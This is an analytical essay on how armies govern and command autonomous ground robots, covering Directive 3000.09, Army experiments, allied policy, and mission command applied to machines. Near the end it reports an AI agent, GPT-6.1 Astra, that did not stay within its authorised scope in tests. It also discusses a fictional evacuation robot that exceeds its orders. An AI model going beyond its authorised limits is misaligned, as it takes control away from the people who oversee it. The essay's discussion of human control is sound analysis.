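The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

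Under these definitions, the supply vehicle from Ukraine falls outside the directive if it has no gun, however well it drives itself. If it carries a machine gun that a soldier aims by remote control, the directive applies. If software marks possible targets and the operator chooses which to shoot, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the builders add a mode in which the weapon picks its own targets inside a grid square, it becomes autonomous, and senior officials have to approve it twice.

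The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must then agree before *fielding*, or operational use. The deputy secretary of defence may waive the review in an urgent case.

Some autonomous weapons don't need this review. A turret supervised by an operator may pick its own targets to defend a robot vehicle, as long as it fires only at equipment. A UGV could therefore shoot down attacking drones by itself, with a soldier ready to stop it, and its builders would need only ordinary approval. A similar exemption covers the defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack.

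Singer's swarm would need the review because its commander ranks types of target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not. So an operator who sends a swarm after one formation he has picked out may be using a semi-autonomous weapon, but if he tells it to prefer tanks to trucks and lets it search, the weapon is autonomous.

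All of these weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and no clause requires a person to approve each shot. The judgment may consist of choosing the area, time and kind of target beforehand.

The rule that comes closest to covering a lost link requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get the operator's input before continuing. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must break off. An autonomous weapon that is still within its limits may continue without a link if its approved design allows this. The directive lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to acceptable levels.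 It doesn't specify where the vehicle should drive while it waits.

The directive also reverses the Army's usual order of work by requiring reviewers to check that a new autonomous weapon's doctrine, tactics and training have been shown to work before the Army fields it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so the Army can still try a weapon with soldiers before it settles the doctrine. A weapon such as an armed robot also needs a new review if a software update substantially changes its algorithms or intended targets beyond what the reviewers approved.

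Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) welcomed the newer text of the directive as a procedure that officials could follow, with a flowchart and a working group to advise them, though it put no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) likewise saw the directive as a sign that the department took its procedures seriously, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both assessments seem fair, because the directive makes it hard to field a badly tested weapon by accident but still allows the department to field well-tested ones.

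### The revision ordered in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2023 review as the current procedure. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version since, so outsiders still have to work from the 2023 text.

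The memorandum gives at least one instruction about content. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual reviews are to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level stay personally accountable for their legal obligations. Most other signs point to looser rules. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

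Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He argued that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In the letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the department had assessed the risk that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights.

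Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the existing definitions need an update and that the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" is a critical gap. In the tank example, whether a swarm needs six senior approvals or none depends on what counts as a "specific" group.

The Joint Staff went further in April 2026, when it revised its doctrine on *targeting*, the procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. A new chapter describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter also says fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious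 moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the document doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be current American practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it, and the targeting chapter treats it as a stage to move beyond.

### The Army's manuals and its robot platoon

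The doctrine overhaul that the Army announced in March 2026 is mainly about small aerial drones. The Army had already added two relevant instructions to Field Manual 3-0, its main manual on operations, in March 2025. Units should protect themselves against constant observation and "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". Army schools were also finishing one manual on using small drones and revising another on shooting them down. An infantry captain who has just received four armed unmanned ground vehicles would find the general idea of sending robots first in this doctrine, but not instructions for doing it.

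*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) gives the most detailed account, which comes from an experiment. In September 2023 the Army chose a company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to form its first platoon of soldiers and robots. The platoon had 18 infantry soldiers: four in the headquarters, five in an air section and nine in a ground section. The ground section ran three armed vehicles called ORIGINs, which usually carried machine guns, and two unarmed four-legged robots that scouted buildings and hidden ground.

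Each ORIGIN had a driver and a team leader who also worked the gun. A staff sergeant controlled the three vehicles the way a weapons squad leader controls machine guns, setting their rate of fire and keeping the enemy under fire. The robots fitted into an existing chain of command with almost no change. They saved little manpower, since nine soldiers could have carried several machine guns themselves. The benefit was safety, because the soldiers could stay behind while the robots met the enemy.

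On the map, the planners placed robotic aircraft in a "forward line of robotics – air", robotic ground vehicles in a second line behind it, and soldiers behind both. General James Rainey, then head of Futures Command, said the aim was to risk robots rather than soldiers' lives in first contact with the enemy.

With manufacturers' representatives on hand at the start, the platoon could operate all the equipment after a week and diagnose faults after about two. Timing was harder to learn, and soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots had drawn the enemy's first shots, losing the protection the robots were there to provide. Radios, drones and robots could also jam one another unless somebody planned the frequencies. The ground robots had limited range, power and toughness, and worked further out only when a drone relayed the signal.

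The air section reportedly destroyed whole platoons and armoured vehicles in the exercises before any soldier fired. This account was written by the company that ran the experiment, and it includes no count of losses or comparison with an ordinary platoon. The problems it describes are probably more useful than the successes, because few people would have predicted, without running the exercises, that the infantry would be too quick to shoot.

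### New formations and new commands

The Army planned to field its first regular "human-machine integrated formation" platoons by 2027, with one version for armoured units and another for infantry, according to The Washington Times (2025). Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, of the Army office in charge of these formations, wanted to give the different machines standard controls and push the line of robots as far forward as possible.

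The Army has been less consistent about larger units. It closed a 600-member "Unmanned Assault Battalion" in Europe less than a year after creating it, and legislators of both parties sent a letter of protest. Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports the reasoning of Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting Army commander in Europe and Africa. He said that Ukraine and Russia have created whole brigades and forces for uncrewed systems, while the US Army spreads drones across all its units so that all of them learn.

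On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Under his memo, described in Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), the Army staff must quickly work out how autonomous systems fit into at least six types of unit, from armour to engineers. Personnel officials must add drone and robotics specialists to every unit where they are relevant, and buyers must prioritise several types of robot for fielding by the 2028 fiscal year.

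Within a fortnight the Army had established FASCOM, at least in name, by redesignating a command that was about eight months old. Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* lists its first trials, including an autonomous artillery battery and watercraft company in one corps, an armoured reconnaissance company in another, and a company for breaching obstacles in a third. Soldiers in these corps will test equipment, judge tactics and recommend what the rest of the Army should copy. This is consistent with Norrie's approach if the special units are temporary, but making them permanent would move the Army some way towards the Ukrainian model he contrasted it with.

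Above FASCOM, Hegseth wants a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command for all the services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version. Congress must pass a law to create a command of this type, though the memo's signatories think Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it doesn't. Officials were to tell the services by 4 December how to set up careers in robotics. Those careers may matter more to a platoon than the general's rank, because people need to stay in a robotics job long enough to become good at it.

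### Allies and China

Other governments' published papers are mostly about the decision to kill. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This wording is about as open to interpretation as the American requirement for "appropriate" human judgment. A British concept note from 2018, *Human-Machine Teaming*, comes closer to describing life in a unit, but concept notes explore the future and aren't binding.

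France has set a firmer but narrower limit. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised the country to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions that remain under human command. This limit could still allow a turret that picks targets within bounds set by its commander.

The Australian Army published a robotics strategy in 2018 and revised it in 2022. The Army wants robots to lighten soldiers' loads, help with decisions, protect the force and add mass. The concept of a 100-soldier company with a battlegroup's combat power is based on the same ideas. Of the allied plans, Australia's is the clearest about where robots would be placed, which is inside the infantry company.

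NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. Two of them require that people remain responsible and that users can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, are very similar. Such principles help allies buy and operate equipment together, but each member still writes the drills for its own soldiers.

China's armed forces don't publish their combat regulations, so the public evidence comes mostly from diplomatic papers. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China described the weapons that concerned it as, among other things, impossible to stop once started and indiscriminate in effect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a robot that could be switched off would fall outside the description even if it chose every target itself. A 2021 Chinese position paper called for weapons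 to stay under human control, but neither paper specifies what a Chinese platoon commander may order a robot to do.

### The four practical questions

The comparison is fullest for the American directive, the experimental platoon and Ukrainian practice.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Experimental US platoon | Ukrainian practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot sits | Each service decides | In a specialist platoon that supports an infantry battalion or company | Often in dedicated robot units within brigades or regiments |
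| Who may order it to fire | A commander or operator, using "appropriate" judgment; some weapons may then choose targets | The ground section's staff sergeant directs the gunners | Normally a soldier at the controls |
| Who maintains it | Each service must arrange support | The platoon's soldiers, with manufacturers' help in early training | Crews repair many vehicles themselves |
| What happens when the link fails | It breaks off or asks the operator if it can't stay within its limits | A drone can relay the signal to prevent a break | Some units are trying self-driving software |

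The answers on maintenance are the thinnest. The American specialists will include the 390A robotics technicians, warrant officers whose first posts became active in October 2026, but the Army is still filling these jobs almost twenty years after Foster-Miller's complaint. Young and Winstead also don't describe a drill for when an ORIGIN carrying a loaded machine gun stops responding. The platoon could manage without one in an exercise, but a regular unit would need to know who may approach the vehicle and whether to recover or destroy it.

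### Rules first, or practice first?

One Ukrainian strike unit says it works without any existing doctrine. Its soldiers can't wait for a manual, and Ukrainian operations such as Vivaldi suggest that an army can start using robots without one.

Two retired American soldiers, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, want the US Army to learn in a similar way, though in training. They argue, Military Times reports, that autonomy starts to matter when a brigade has enough robots doing enough jobs to change how it fights. They therefore want brigades to train with large numbers of imperfect machines at their home bases and find the failures there. A trial with one robot can't show what happens when forty need batteries and radio frequencies at the same time.

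Doctrine written too early can also lock in a mistake. Singer warned that American forces might make choices that seem brilliant but turn out utterly wrong, as the British and French did between the world wars. If the Army had written its rules for robot platoons in 2022, it would probably have worried about whether soldiers could operate the machines and overlooked the problem of riflemen firing too soon.

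But practice doesn't automatically become doctrine. Ukraine's reward scheme counts only successful missions, and doctrine writers badly need records of the failures too. Ukrainian practices also suit a particular war, with a slow-moving front, cheap vehicles and mostly remote control. And when an army closes an experimental battalion within a year, much of what its soldiers learned may be lost unless someone has already written it down.

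Some rules have to come first because engineers build them into the machine. If a weapon is built without a way to stop it, a later manual can't give the operator one. Gallego's argument also applies here. One wrongly chosen target could lose an ally's trust, so trial and error is a poor way to discover who should have had authority to fire. By contrast, the best distance between a robot and the riflemen behind it can be worked out later in an exercise, where a mistake does little harm.

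RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for Army Futures Command on pairing soldiers with AI for particular tasks, warns that advances in the technology won't carry over smoothly into military units. Cohesion is hard to build even among people. In the best small units, a soldier can recognise a comrade in the dark by his outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style and needs. The study expects civilian experience with AI to help, but only after substantial adaptation.

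The experimental platoon supports this on a small scale. Its soldiers mastered the controls in two weeks, but the rifle platoon facing the enemy still didn't give the robots time to do their job. A manual can include a rule that riflemen hold their fire until the robots have made contact, but they will probably follow it reliably only after practising with the robots often enough to know how long they take.

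## Can a commander give a robot an intent instead of instructions?

Soldiers can learn to wait for a robot, but it is harder to decide what the robot should do when its orders no longer fit the situation and nobody can reach it to change them. Under mission command, human subordinates in that position have to work out for themselves what to do.

Suppose a captain wants ammunition delivered. She could tell a driver to follow the eastern track to a certain barn and unload there. Or she could explain that Second Platoon will run out of ammunition by dusk, and that he must resupply it without revealing its position to the enemy. If a shell has cut the track, a driver who has only the instruction must stop and ask, but one who knows the intent can look for another route. If the platoon has left the barn, he will follow it.

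People control today's UGVs by giving them instructions or steering them with a joystick. The Lava regiment's dispatcher sets a route, and the operator at Fort Knox marked a grid. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes a more ambitious US Army research programme, Command of Robotic Systems, which aims to fit robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" so that operating them doesn't take up most of soldiers' attention.

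### Bunker's ratings and the 2026 revision

The U.S. Army's manual on command and control (C2), *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists seven principles of mission command. In May 2020 Robert Bunker, a security scholar who taught at the US Army War College, rated whether a machine could apply each of them. His opening summary, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), described mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human C2". In April 2026 four researchers based in Australia, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, revised his ratings in *Meaningful Human Command* and were much more hopeful.

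| Can a machine apply it? | Bunker, 2020 | Revision of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

According to Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed Bunker's paper, Bunker thought a program could calculate competence and risk without emotion, but could not handle trust, because trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience. He thought a machine could understand an order logically but not morally. It could follow an intent only where the problem was mathematically well defined, as in chess, go or poker, and it would fall further behind people as the situation became more complex.

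Hepworth and colleagues attribute their changes to recent advances in AI and to their review of the research. The advances are real, but the four researchers didn't test a machine, and they relied heavily on a fictional story about an evacuation. They also lowered the standard by counting a working model of the mission as good enough, while accepting that a machine can't understand an order as a person does. Bunker had already granted that machines have logical understanding, so much of the disagreement is about whether a subordinate also needs moral understanding.

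### What each principle asks for

*Competence* comes first because a commander decides how much to delegate by judging what a subordinate can do. Armies build it through training and experience, and commanders keep reassessing it. A machine can be competent at a task, but its performance in new conditions is harder to predict. A commander who has seen a corporal navigate well at night can guess how he'll manage in fog. The same guess about a robot may be badly wrong, because driving well on a dry track is weak evidence that it can handle mud.

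*Mutual trust* requires the commander to rely on the subordinate, and the subordinate to believe that the commander will support a decision made in good faith. Without that belief, people protect themselves by waiting for orders. Both assessments conclude that a machine can't trust anyone, but a robot also doesn't fear blame, so it doesn't need the reassurance that a nervous lieutenant needs in order to act. The commander's trust in the robot still matters, and Hepworth and colleagues think well-founded confidence may be enough if the robot is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

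*Shared understanding* means that everyone has the same picture of the problem, the purpose and the risks. The US Army's manual illustrates it with letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman what he wanted done and left him "free to execute it" in his own way. Sherman replied with a plan, and showed that he understood the purpose of his campaign by explaining that he would keep the Confederate army in front of him too busy to send troops against Grant.

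Armies call this kind of reply a *backbrief*, and a machine can produce something like one by reading its orders back. A commander would learn more by asking it what it would do if the destination moved. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured only the human side of shared understanding, mostly with questionnaires. They write that a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". That does not seem to support a rating of "yes".

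*Commander's intent* should be a short paragraph that soldiers can remember. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could express an intent to a swarm if the software shared enough reference points with the soldier. The soldier would state the objective, the wider purpose, and any limits and preferences, and the software would give the soldier an estimate of the chance of success. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to collect those reference points as data from the same sort of map exercises and wargames that officers learn from.

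Intents are short because people leave out whatever the listener already knows, which is a problem for the proposal to give them to robots. A captain who wants ammunition delivered by dusk doesn't add that the driver mustn't run over the wounded. Engineers have to train all of this unstated knowledge into the robot or write it down. If they write it all down, the commander's short intent depends on a very long set of instructions.

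*Mission orders* specify the result and leave the method open. This principle suits machines best. Route-planning software already takes a destination, a deadline and forbidden areas, and works out the route. Doctrine also adjusts for weaker subordinates. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) advises commanders to give more detailed orders to an inexperienced team and to keep tighter control where trust is low.

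Both armies make *disciplined initiative* a duty. Subordinates must act when their orders no longer apply, and doing nothing deserves harsher criticism than an honest error of judgement. The American manual's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy they found, and some German reports overestimated their strength tenfold. No order covered this situation, but the soldiers knew they were there to keep the enemy away from the landing beaches, and they did so from wherever they came down.

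A UGV in the wrong valley would probably just fail to match its surroundings to its map. Hepworth and colleagues describe a narrower kind of initiative, in which software combines its basic actions into a sequence that nobody programmed in advance. A robot might well find a new route this way, but it would find it much harder to recognise that the job had changed.

*Risk acceptance* got a "yes" both times, which may be the most doubtful rating of all. A machine can estimate that one road is twice as dangerous as another if it has good data about an enemy who is trying to mislead it, but accepting that danger is different from estimating it. In an evacuation, the wounded soldier bears the risk and the commander takes responsibility for it, while the robot has nothing at stake.

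The Australian list has an eighth principle, *verification*, which obliges the commander to keep checking how the mission is going. Neither assessment rates it, although a commander with a robot subordinate would need it badly. Like some of the other principles, it is addressed to the commander. Michael (2020), an American air force major, reads all seven this way in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he finished eight days before Bunker's paper came out. He called the principles a wise approach to using such weapons, partly because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker. He and Bunker can both be right, because a commander can follow the principles in deciding where to send a weapon that couldn't follow them itself.

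### Control or command?

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that a person understand a weapon's action well enough, and in time, to direct or stop it. It arose from the worry that autonomous weapons might roam a wide area unsupervised for a long time. Hepworth and colleagues identify four elements common to earlier studies. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers must make the weapon predictable and test it thoroughly. Somebody must be accountable at every stage from design to disposal.

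The International Committee of the Red Cross argues on humanitarian grounds that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in time and switch them off, because the weapons' effects are difficult to anticipate and limit. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. The case for human control is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone's predictions being right. If the designers overlooked something, a person who can still stop the attack may prevent the worst of the harm.

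Hepworth and colleagues want to replace this with *meaningful human command*, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and the machine acts on its own within them. They argue that a machine in need of constant supervision is vulnerable, because an enemy can attack the radio link. Supervision also slows the machine to human speed, and they find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict it until the autonomy is worth little. Finally, armies already assign responsibility through command. A colonel answers for what a battalion does without watching every soldier. (Whether that works when the subordinate is a machine is a question about blame, which needs its own treatment.)

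The term *advance control directive* comes from Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023). She modelled it on the advance care directive, which a patient can sign to tell doctors what to do if he can no longer decide for himself. The military version authorises a machine's future actions before it goes out. Devitt had three situations in mind: many machines acting at once, machines that act too fast for people to follow, and machines that do almost nothing for so long that nobody could stay attentive.

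The people who sign such a directive would first have to learn how the machine behaves through trials and exercises. Simulations could slow down a fast system so that the signatories could work through each of its decisions, or speed up an undersea patrol in which little happens for weeks. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers this as a method and does not specify the legal limits a real directive would need.

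Her version requires much less of the machine. Under a directive, it has to recognise which of the permitted situations it is in, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want it to interpret what the commander was trying to achieve. A directive is also easier to check, since investigators can compare what the machine did with what the document allowed. But it covers only the situations somebody anticipated. Devitt concedes that a contract may not explain behaviour that nobody expected, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. The medical comparison is also slightly too reassuring, because a commander puts other people at risk, not just himself as a patient does.

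The choice between control and command is less stark than it looks. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control needn't mean remote driving, and a vehicle under their kind of command would still need trained operators, thorough testing and someone accountable. According to the U.S. Army's manual, "effective command is impossible without control". The remaining dispute is over whether a machine may carry on when nobody can stop it.

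Few people would object if an ammunition cart kept following its commander's intent after losing its radio link. The Red Cross would object to a gun that picks human targets even if the radio were working. American policy falls in between, since it lets an approved weapon continue without a link within limits of time and area. Hepworth and colleagues believe that meaningful human command can cover every military use of AI, but their example is a vehicle that carries a casualty and doesn't fire at anyone, which is about the easiest case they could have picked.

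### The evacuation

A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious beside it. His team controls the bleeding, but he needs surgery at once. Headquarters refuses to send an aircraft because of anti-aircraft weapons in the area, so the commander decides to use one of the unit's UGVs. The medic loads the soldier onto it, and his vital signs appear on a tablet and on the vehicle's console.

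The commander speaks the order in ordinary language. The robot offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one where debris may block the way, and a well-hidden one that is steep and might drain the battery. The commander chooses the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The commander also tells the robot to "notify me with a recommendation" if a detour from the planned route adds more than 5% to the travel time. The robot repeats the mission, route and main constraints, then sets off.

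The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust that could give it away. It slows down, adding 2 to 3% to the journey, and reports this to the commander, who agrees. Then it comes to a fallen tree it can't pass, and the way round would add 7%. It sends a message explaining the detour and reporting that the casualty is stable, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It sends another message saying that it is going ahead immediately, and takes the detour. The messages reach the commander when the vehicle is partway round, and he approves. The soldier arrives at the field hospital, where a surgical team is waiting.

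Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative. Whether the robot broke its orders depends on how one reads the 5% clause. Read literally, it requires the robot to report, which the robot tried to do. But a commander who asks for a recommendation presumably expects to make the decision. They later treat the figure as a limit, describing the detour as "originally unapproved", and their commander notes that the robot exceeded its risk threshold. On that reading, the robot broke its orders and the commander forgave it.

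A human driver would have had clear guidance. Australian doctrine expects subordinates who can't contact their commander to depart from the plan if necessary and report as soon as they can. American doctrine is firmer and uses the word "must". A corporal with a dying man in the back would have done his duty by taking the detour, and would have had to justify parking beside the tree instead.

Both doctrines also require a subordinate to consider whether his action serves the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. The detour obviously served the intent. Its effect on the wider operation is unknown, because the story leaves out who else was using that ground. If another unit had planned to shell it, the robot would have needed that information.

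The clause also has problems. It applies only when the robot leaves the route, so the delay from slowing down for the dust didn't count towards the 5%. If the 7% came on top of that delay, the journey took 9 or 10% longer than planned. A robot that made three 4% detours might never have reported any of them, unless its software kept a running total.

### What "stop and wait" would have cost

The story gives no travel time, but if the drive should have taken an hour, the commander's 5% is three minutes and the 7% detour takes four minutes and twelve seconds, so the robot went over by 72 seconds.

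A rule to stop and wait for approval would have caused a much longer delay. If hills were blocking the signal, waiting wouldn't have brought it back, and the vehicle might have stood by the tree until somebody came looking for it. A more sensible rule would send the vehicle back to the last place where it had a signal. If that was three minutes away, driving there and back would alone have taken six minutes, longer than the whole detour. During the delay, the unconscious man on the vehicle would have been exposed to enemy drones.

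The robot was right to go ahead given the facts of the story, but Hepworth and colleagues chose those facts. Their robot correctly judges that it can't pass the tree but can manage the other path. It also gets the delay and the casualty's condition right, and it puts his life ahead of the 5%. The researchers say openly that the vehicle is fictional, and they imagine that the army trained and certified it for such missions months before. The commander approves only after the robot has left the track, so the approval isn't evidence that the robot judged well.

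If the detour had ended in a bog, stopping would look like the better choice. A vehicle that waits on its planned route is easy to find, but one that has rerouted itself in a dead zone could be anywhere within several kilometres, and rescuers might search the wrong track first.

The robot in the story gets more freedom when it loses contact, and an enemy can make it lose contact. An enemy who felled a tree and jammed the radio might push it onto a path of his choosing. People fall for this too, but a soldier who noticed fresh saw marks on the trunk would at least get suspicious.

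One more sentence in the order would have solved most of the problem. The commander could have told the robot that if it couldn't reach him within a minute, it could take any covered detour of up to 10% or, if there was none, should drive back to where it last had a signal. This is Devitt's idea on a small scale. The robot would have needed no initiative because it would have been following an instruction.

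The commander in the story had already made most of the important choices. He picked the route, ranked concealment above speed and set the threshold, so the robot only had to drive. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects to calling this kind of delegation mission command among human soldiers. If a commander delegates only the execution, mission command becomes "a rather empty concept", since even the Russian approach to command delegates execution.

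A harder version of the story would have a second wounded soldier beside the track. A human driver might squeeze him in, or leave a bandage and mark the spot on the map. The 5% clause doesn't help here, and the intent to save a life could justify either stopping for him or driving on. Intent is most valuable in such situations, and Hepworth and colleagues give no reason to think that a machine could handle them.

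A robot that did well once might have done so for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues describe a hypothetical supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. The soldiers take this for loyalty, but a software quirk makes it favour a familiar beacon. Similarly, a vehicle that takes the right detour might have a good model of the mission, or its designers might have given travel time a high weight. To tell which, a commander would have to see it deal with many different obstacles, including some where the quickest detour was the wrong one.

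### AI agents that exceed their limits

Some evidence on whether AI stays within limits comes from *AI agents*, software that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In September 2026 Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

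The fictional commander praised behaviour quite similar to what OpenAI treated as a defect. Both systems exceeded their authorisation. The robot had a good purpose and reported what it had done, but an agent that oversteps may also be pursuing its assigned task, so a good purpose can't be the only test. Software engineers mostly want a system to stop at the limits of its permission, but under mission command a subordinate must exceed those limits when the purpose demands it. A robot would somehow have to do both.

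How far the finding applies to vehicles depends mainly on the software that runs them. The fictional UGV takes a spoken order and works out what the commander wants. The obvious way to build that today is with a language model, the kind of software OpenAI was testing, so the vehicle could have the same fault. The self-driving vehicles in Ukraine and at Fort Knox have a much narrower job. Their software can steer, speed up, slow down and stop, which gives it far fewer ways to exceed its orders than an agent that can write programs and use a network.

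Some limits are also easier to enforce on a vehicle. A separate, very simple program could compare its position with a boundary on the map and apply the brakes, whatever the main software commanded. The 5% rule could be enforced the same way because it is arithmetic, but nobody can write a similar check for "don't endanger other units". A vehicle that does exceed its limits has physical consequences. OpenAI could hold its model back after a bad test, but an army that discovers the fault during a real evacuation can't repeat it.

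One company's tests of one model are a good reason not to assume, as Hepworth and colleagues do in their story, that a machine that can interpret an intent will also stop when it should. The tests can't provide a failure rate for UGVs.

A commander can reduce the problem by separating the limits the robot may never cross from those it may cross if it can't get an answer. In the evacuation, the edge of a minefield would be an absolute limit and the 5% a flexible one. The fictional commander didn't distinguish between them, so the robot had to guess.

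### Starting with tight orders

Australian doctrine describes a range from mission command to *prescriptive command*, in which the commander gives detailed orders and expects strict compliance. The doctrine leans towards mission command but accepts prescriptive orders where a miscalculation could be disastrous. Its main example of mixing the two involves new machines.

In mid-1918 Lieutenant General John Monash planned an attack on the French village of Hamel in which infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft would work closely together, which was a new approach. He had seen the confusion in Flanders the year before, when tanks and infantry fought without proper coordination. Monash wanted the tanks to lead. His subordinates preferred to send the infantry in behind a moving artillery barrage, with the tanks in support, and he agreed. But once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone stick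 to a single plan. His troops took the village in 93 minutes.

An army could introduce self-driving vehicles in much the same way, with people arguing freely over the plan and the robots following it strictly. A unit might start by letting a supply vehicle choose detours of up to 2% without asking, and reviewing each one afterwards. If the choices proved sound over a few hundred trips, on dry tracks, in rain and under jamming, the commander could raise the figure to 5 or 10%. Supply runs in training are a good way to build that record, because a bad detour there means an hour's delay and a flat battery.

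## How many robots can one soldier command?

A vehicle that is allowed to choose its own detours interrupts its operator less often, so the operator has time for another vehicle. Armies badly want this. If every ground robot in Ukraine needs a driver for its whole trip, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of drivers needed, and Ukraine turned to robots partly because it is short of soldiers. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, retired American soldiers who want brigades to train with large numbers of robots, expect soldiers to progress from operating one machine to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams, and eventually to commanding autonomous formations. They argue, according to Military Times, that a brigade can't expand its use of autonomy if every vehicle occupies a soldier full time.

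The US Army also expects to lose many machines. It wound down its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme because of cost and the danger from FPV drones, and now prefers large numbers of cheap, expendable systems, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. Defense Daily's *Army Maneuver Leaders Want Common Controller, More Autonomy To Effect Robotic-Enabled Formations* reports that officials at the Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence want fewer people to operate more vehicles.

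A soldier's attention limits how many robots he or she can command. A radio can send the same order to fifty vehicles at once, but somebody still has to notice when one has driven into a ditch, work out how it got there, and decide whether to back it out.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably well while nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* is how long a soldier needs to deal with the robot, including time to look at the screen and understand the situation. Both depend on the place as well as the machine. A supply vehicle might work alone for ten minutes on a straight farm track but only fifteen seconds in a ruined village. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used these ideas to work out how much free time a robot leaves its operator, and whether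 the operator could use that time to manage more robots.

The number of robots one person can operate at once is the *fan-out*. The usual estimate divides neglect time (how long a robot can run unattended) by interaction time (how long it then needs a person's attention) and adds one. If a supply vehicle runs unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of a soldier's time, the estimate is 60/20 + 1 = 4 vehicles. After dealing with vehicle A, the soldier has 60 seconds to deal with B, C and D before A needs help again. The "plus one" is the vehicle the soldier is dealing with while the other three run by themselves.

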